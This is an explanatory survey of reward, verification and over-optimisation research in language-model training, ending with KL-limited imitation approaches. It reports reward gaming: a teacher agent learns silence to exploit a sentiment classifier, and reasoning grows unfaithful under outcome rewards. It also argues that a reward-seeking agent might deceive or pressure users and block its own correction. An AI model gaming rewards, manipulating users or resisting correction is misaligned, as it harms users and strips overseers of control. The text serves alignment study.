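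Sharpening can help because a model that writes one token at a time often misses its own most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, and that "A" has three equally likely continuations while "B" has only one. If the model always picks the most likely next token, it starts with "A" and ends up with an answer that has a probability of 20%, even though the answer starting with "B" has a probability of 40%. Sampling several answers and comparing their probabilities would find the more likely one.

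Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from a model, kept the most probable one, and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. This raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% in relative terms on competition maths and by 2% on school maths, compared with picking the most likely token each time. Selecting by probability sometimes made answers worse. GPT-3.5, for example, lost accuracy on school maths because its most probable answers were its shortest, which left out the working.

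The ceiling here is the accuracy of the model's most likely answers, including its misconceptions. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to reach it must grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely answer. If p is one in 10,000, that means thousands of samples. Deliberate exploration can avoid this growth for some kinds of model, but it doesn't lead to a better answer.

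A model can also judge its answers by rereading them, which may reveal errors that it made while writing. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what this is worth by the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

If a model answers correctly 40% of the time and, when grading its own answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, then about 52% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between the accuracy of the accepted answers and that of all its answers is 12 points. If the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero and training on the accepted answers does not make it more accurate.

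The gap depended heavily on the task and on the model:

| Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 41.5% | under 1 point |
| Four-by-four Sudoku | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

A model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. Checking a Sudoku grid is much easier than filling it in, yet Song and colleagues found that only the largest models gained anything from checking their own solutions. Smaller models could not reliably check even a four-by-four grid. On maths problems, this gain, as a share of the remaining errors, grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least for some ways of asking the model to check.

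However, the gains soon stopped. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, checking and retraining, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds for both small and large models. Pass@k also fell for large k, perhaps because the models rejected answers that were rare but correct. Some of the early improvement came only from learning the required answer format.

They also had models check one another. The gap grew with a stronger checker and shrank with a stronger writer, because the stronger writer's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. This is a problem for any plan to train an agent with a fixed evaluator, which becomes less useful as the agent improves.

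### When the score rises and quality falls

An inaccurate evaluator can make an agent worse, which is a more serious problem than failing to detect further improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against a reward model improved summaries, but heavy training made them worse, until higher scores went with lower human preference. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one.

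Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for endless human ratings. They let one large reward model play the part of the human and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. They could then compare the score that the policy was maximising with the "true" score at every stage. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the true score well:

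- picking the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the answer with the highest reward-model score out of about 150 brings the true score to its peak of 1.0. Picking from 22,000 answers lowers the true score to 0.75, even though the reward-model score is higher.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. If the measured score is the true score plus random noise that varies as much as the true score does, about half of any gain in the measured score is luck, but the true score still rises. For the true score to fall, the policy must have found answers that the reward model consistently overrates.

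A better evaluator raised the peak true score. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy started with a higher score but gained less than a smaller one, and both peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. In these experiments, the evaluator therefore set a ceiling on how much optimisation was worth doing, and the policy could get worse if optimised further.

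The problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods such as DPO. Correcting for answer length did not fix it and may have made it worse.

Checking against a stored answer is safer, but such checks also fail. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, asked programs and language models whether an answer agreed with a reference. The best model was right in 96% of ordinary cases and 88% of cases chosen because other models disagreed about them. How much these errors matter depends on how often the learner succeeds. Suppose a checker misjudges 4% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones:

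| Share of attempts that are right | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 80% |

At the edge of the learner's ability, most rewards go to wrong answers. If the checker's errors are random, training still favours right answers on average, because a right answer is rewarded 96% of the time and a wrong one 4%. But if the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, the learner can settle on giving that kind.

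Even a reward that measures the right thing doesn't measure anything else. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy rose, and they used two tests to see what had happened to the written reasoning. In one, they cut the reasoning short at each point and checked whether the probability of the model's answer changed. In the other, they gave the reasoning to a second model, with the answer removed, and checked whether also showing it the question changed that model's conclusion.

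In their main experiment, the three-billion-parameter model's reasoning came to matter less to its answer on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 17 it became less sufficient for someone else to reach a conclusion. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the reasoning was adding little. The answers did improve, so this isn't over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense, but anyone who hoped to check the answers by reading the reasoning was worse off. A few good worked examples before reinforcement learning largely fixed the problem, as did an extra reward for reasoning that did well on both measures.

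### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

These failures are mild, and a developer who looks at the outputs will usually notice them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worries about agents whose failures would be more serious or harder to notice. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that reinforcement learning agents could become far more capable than people, but objects that nobody knows which reward would make such an agent behave acceptably.

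Silver and Sutton propose a network that combines signals from the world, such as heart rate and hours of sleep for a user who wants to get fitter, and uses the user's satisfaction to adjust the combination over time. If the agent began to do harm, people would show concern and the reward would change. But an agent rewarded for signs of satisfaction can get them by deceiving or pressuring the user as well as by helping. If it can foresee that a correction will reduce its reward, it also has a reason to prevent the correction.

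Developers have corrected faulty rewards many times, as Silver and Sutton could point out, but the agents involved could not interfere. The over-optimisation experiments partly support Byrnes, because they show that stronger optimisation exposed faults that weaker optimisation did not. However, those experiments involved bad summaries and did not test whether a more capable agent would resist correction.

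His objection does not dispute the claim about performance. A reward for winning at chess can produce a superhuman player, and winning is all that anyone wants from it. But an agent that runs a business may exceed human performance on the measured reward and still produce something that nobody wanted.

### Keeping the agent close to a human-imitating policy

Developers could instead let the agent seek reward only within limits set by a policy that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such an imitator is unlikely to gain total control over humanity, because no human has ever done so and a program that did would be a terrible imitation of one. Some theorists reply that a very good predictor might contain a part that pursues its own goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would only have affected a calculation inside a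 computer, and would have no reason to believe that it could affect anything else.

The usual limit is the KL penalty already used in language-model training. Under it, an action that the imitator would never take stays impossible, and making an action of probability p certain adds log(1/p) to the divergence. A developer can cap the agent's total divergence. With a cap of 1, a disaster that the imitator would cause once in a million runs could happen in at most about 10% of the agent's runs. With a cap of 10, it could happen in about three-quarters of them, so the cap has to be tight.

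A tight limit also restricts good behaviour. If people play a brilliant chess move 1% of the time, always playing it adds 4.6 to the penalty, so a limit of 20 allows only four such moves. Staying near human play helped AlphaStar during training, but an agent whose strength depends on hundreds of inhuman moves would exceed the limit. The penalty applies to the steps, whereas people often care only about the result. For example, an engineer might approve a bridge she would never have thought of designing.

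Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the limit can fail even with this trade-off. Behavioural cloning minimises KL(human‖imitator), which hardly penalises the imitator for giving a little probability to things the human never does. The penalty then limits KL(agent‖imitator), but neither step limits KL(agent‖human). If a person never hangs up on callers and her imitator does so 1% of the time, an agent that also hangs up 1% of the time incurs no penalty.

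An imitator has to assign some probability to odd behaviour, especially in situations that its data don't cover, because it can't predict with certainty what the person would do there. The agent can wait for such a situation and then switch to a simple plan for getting as much reward as possible. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives shorter programs more weight. The penalty for switching depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the goal, the triggering event and the score the agent is aiming for, not on how long the agent acts afterwards. More human data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

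In a practical test, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the student and the imitator. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a small sentiment classifier. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which was apparently better than the score the agent would have been likely to get by talking. Silence was unlikely at first, but once the pattern had started, Mixtral predicted more of it, so continuing used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and judged the unmodified imitator to be the better teacher 89% of the time, or 85% when the agent's budget was 10.

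The experiment used a poor reward, and the teacher's uncooperative behaviour was not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem concerns an imitator nobody could build, and that the experiment confirms only part of their argument. But it does show that a modest divergence budget can allow a lasting change in behaviour, and that developers should measure total divergence rather than divergence per token.

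Their alternative is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If an action has a probability of 2%, 1% and zero under three models, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to a human with the remaining probability. As long as the true model of the person is in the set, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person, and the requests for help become rarer over time.

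Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues expect that it would also limit a superhuman agent's performance, and they propose it as a way to get "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible performance.
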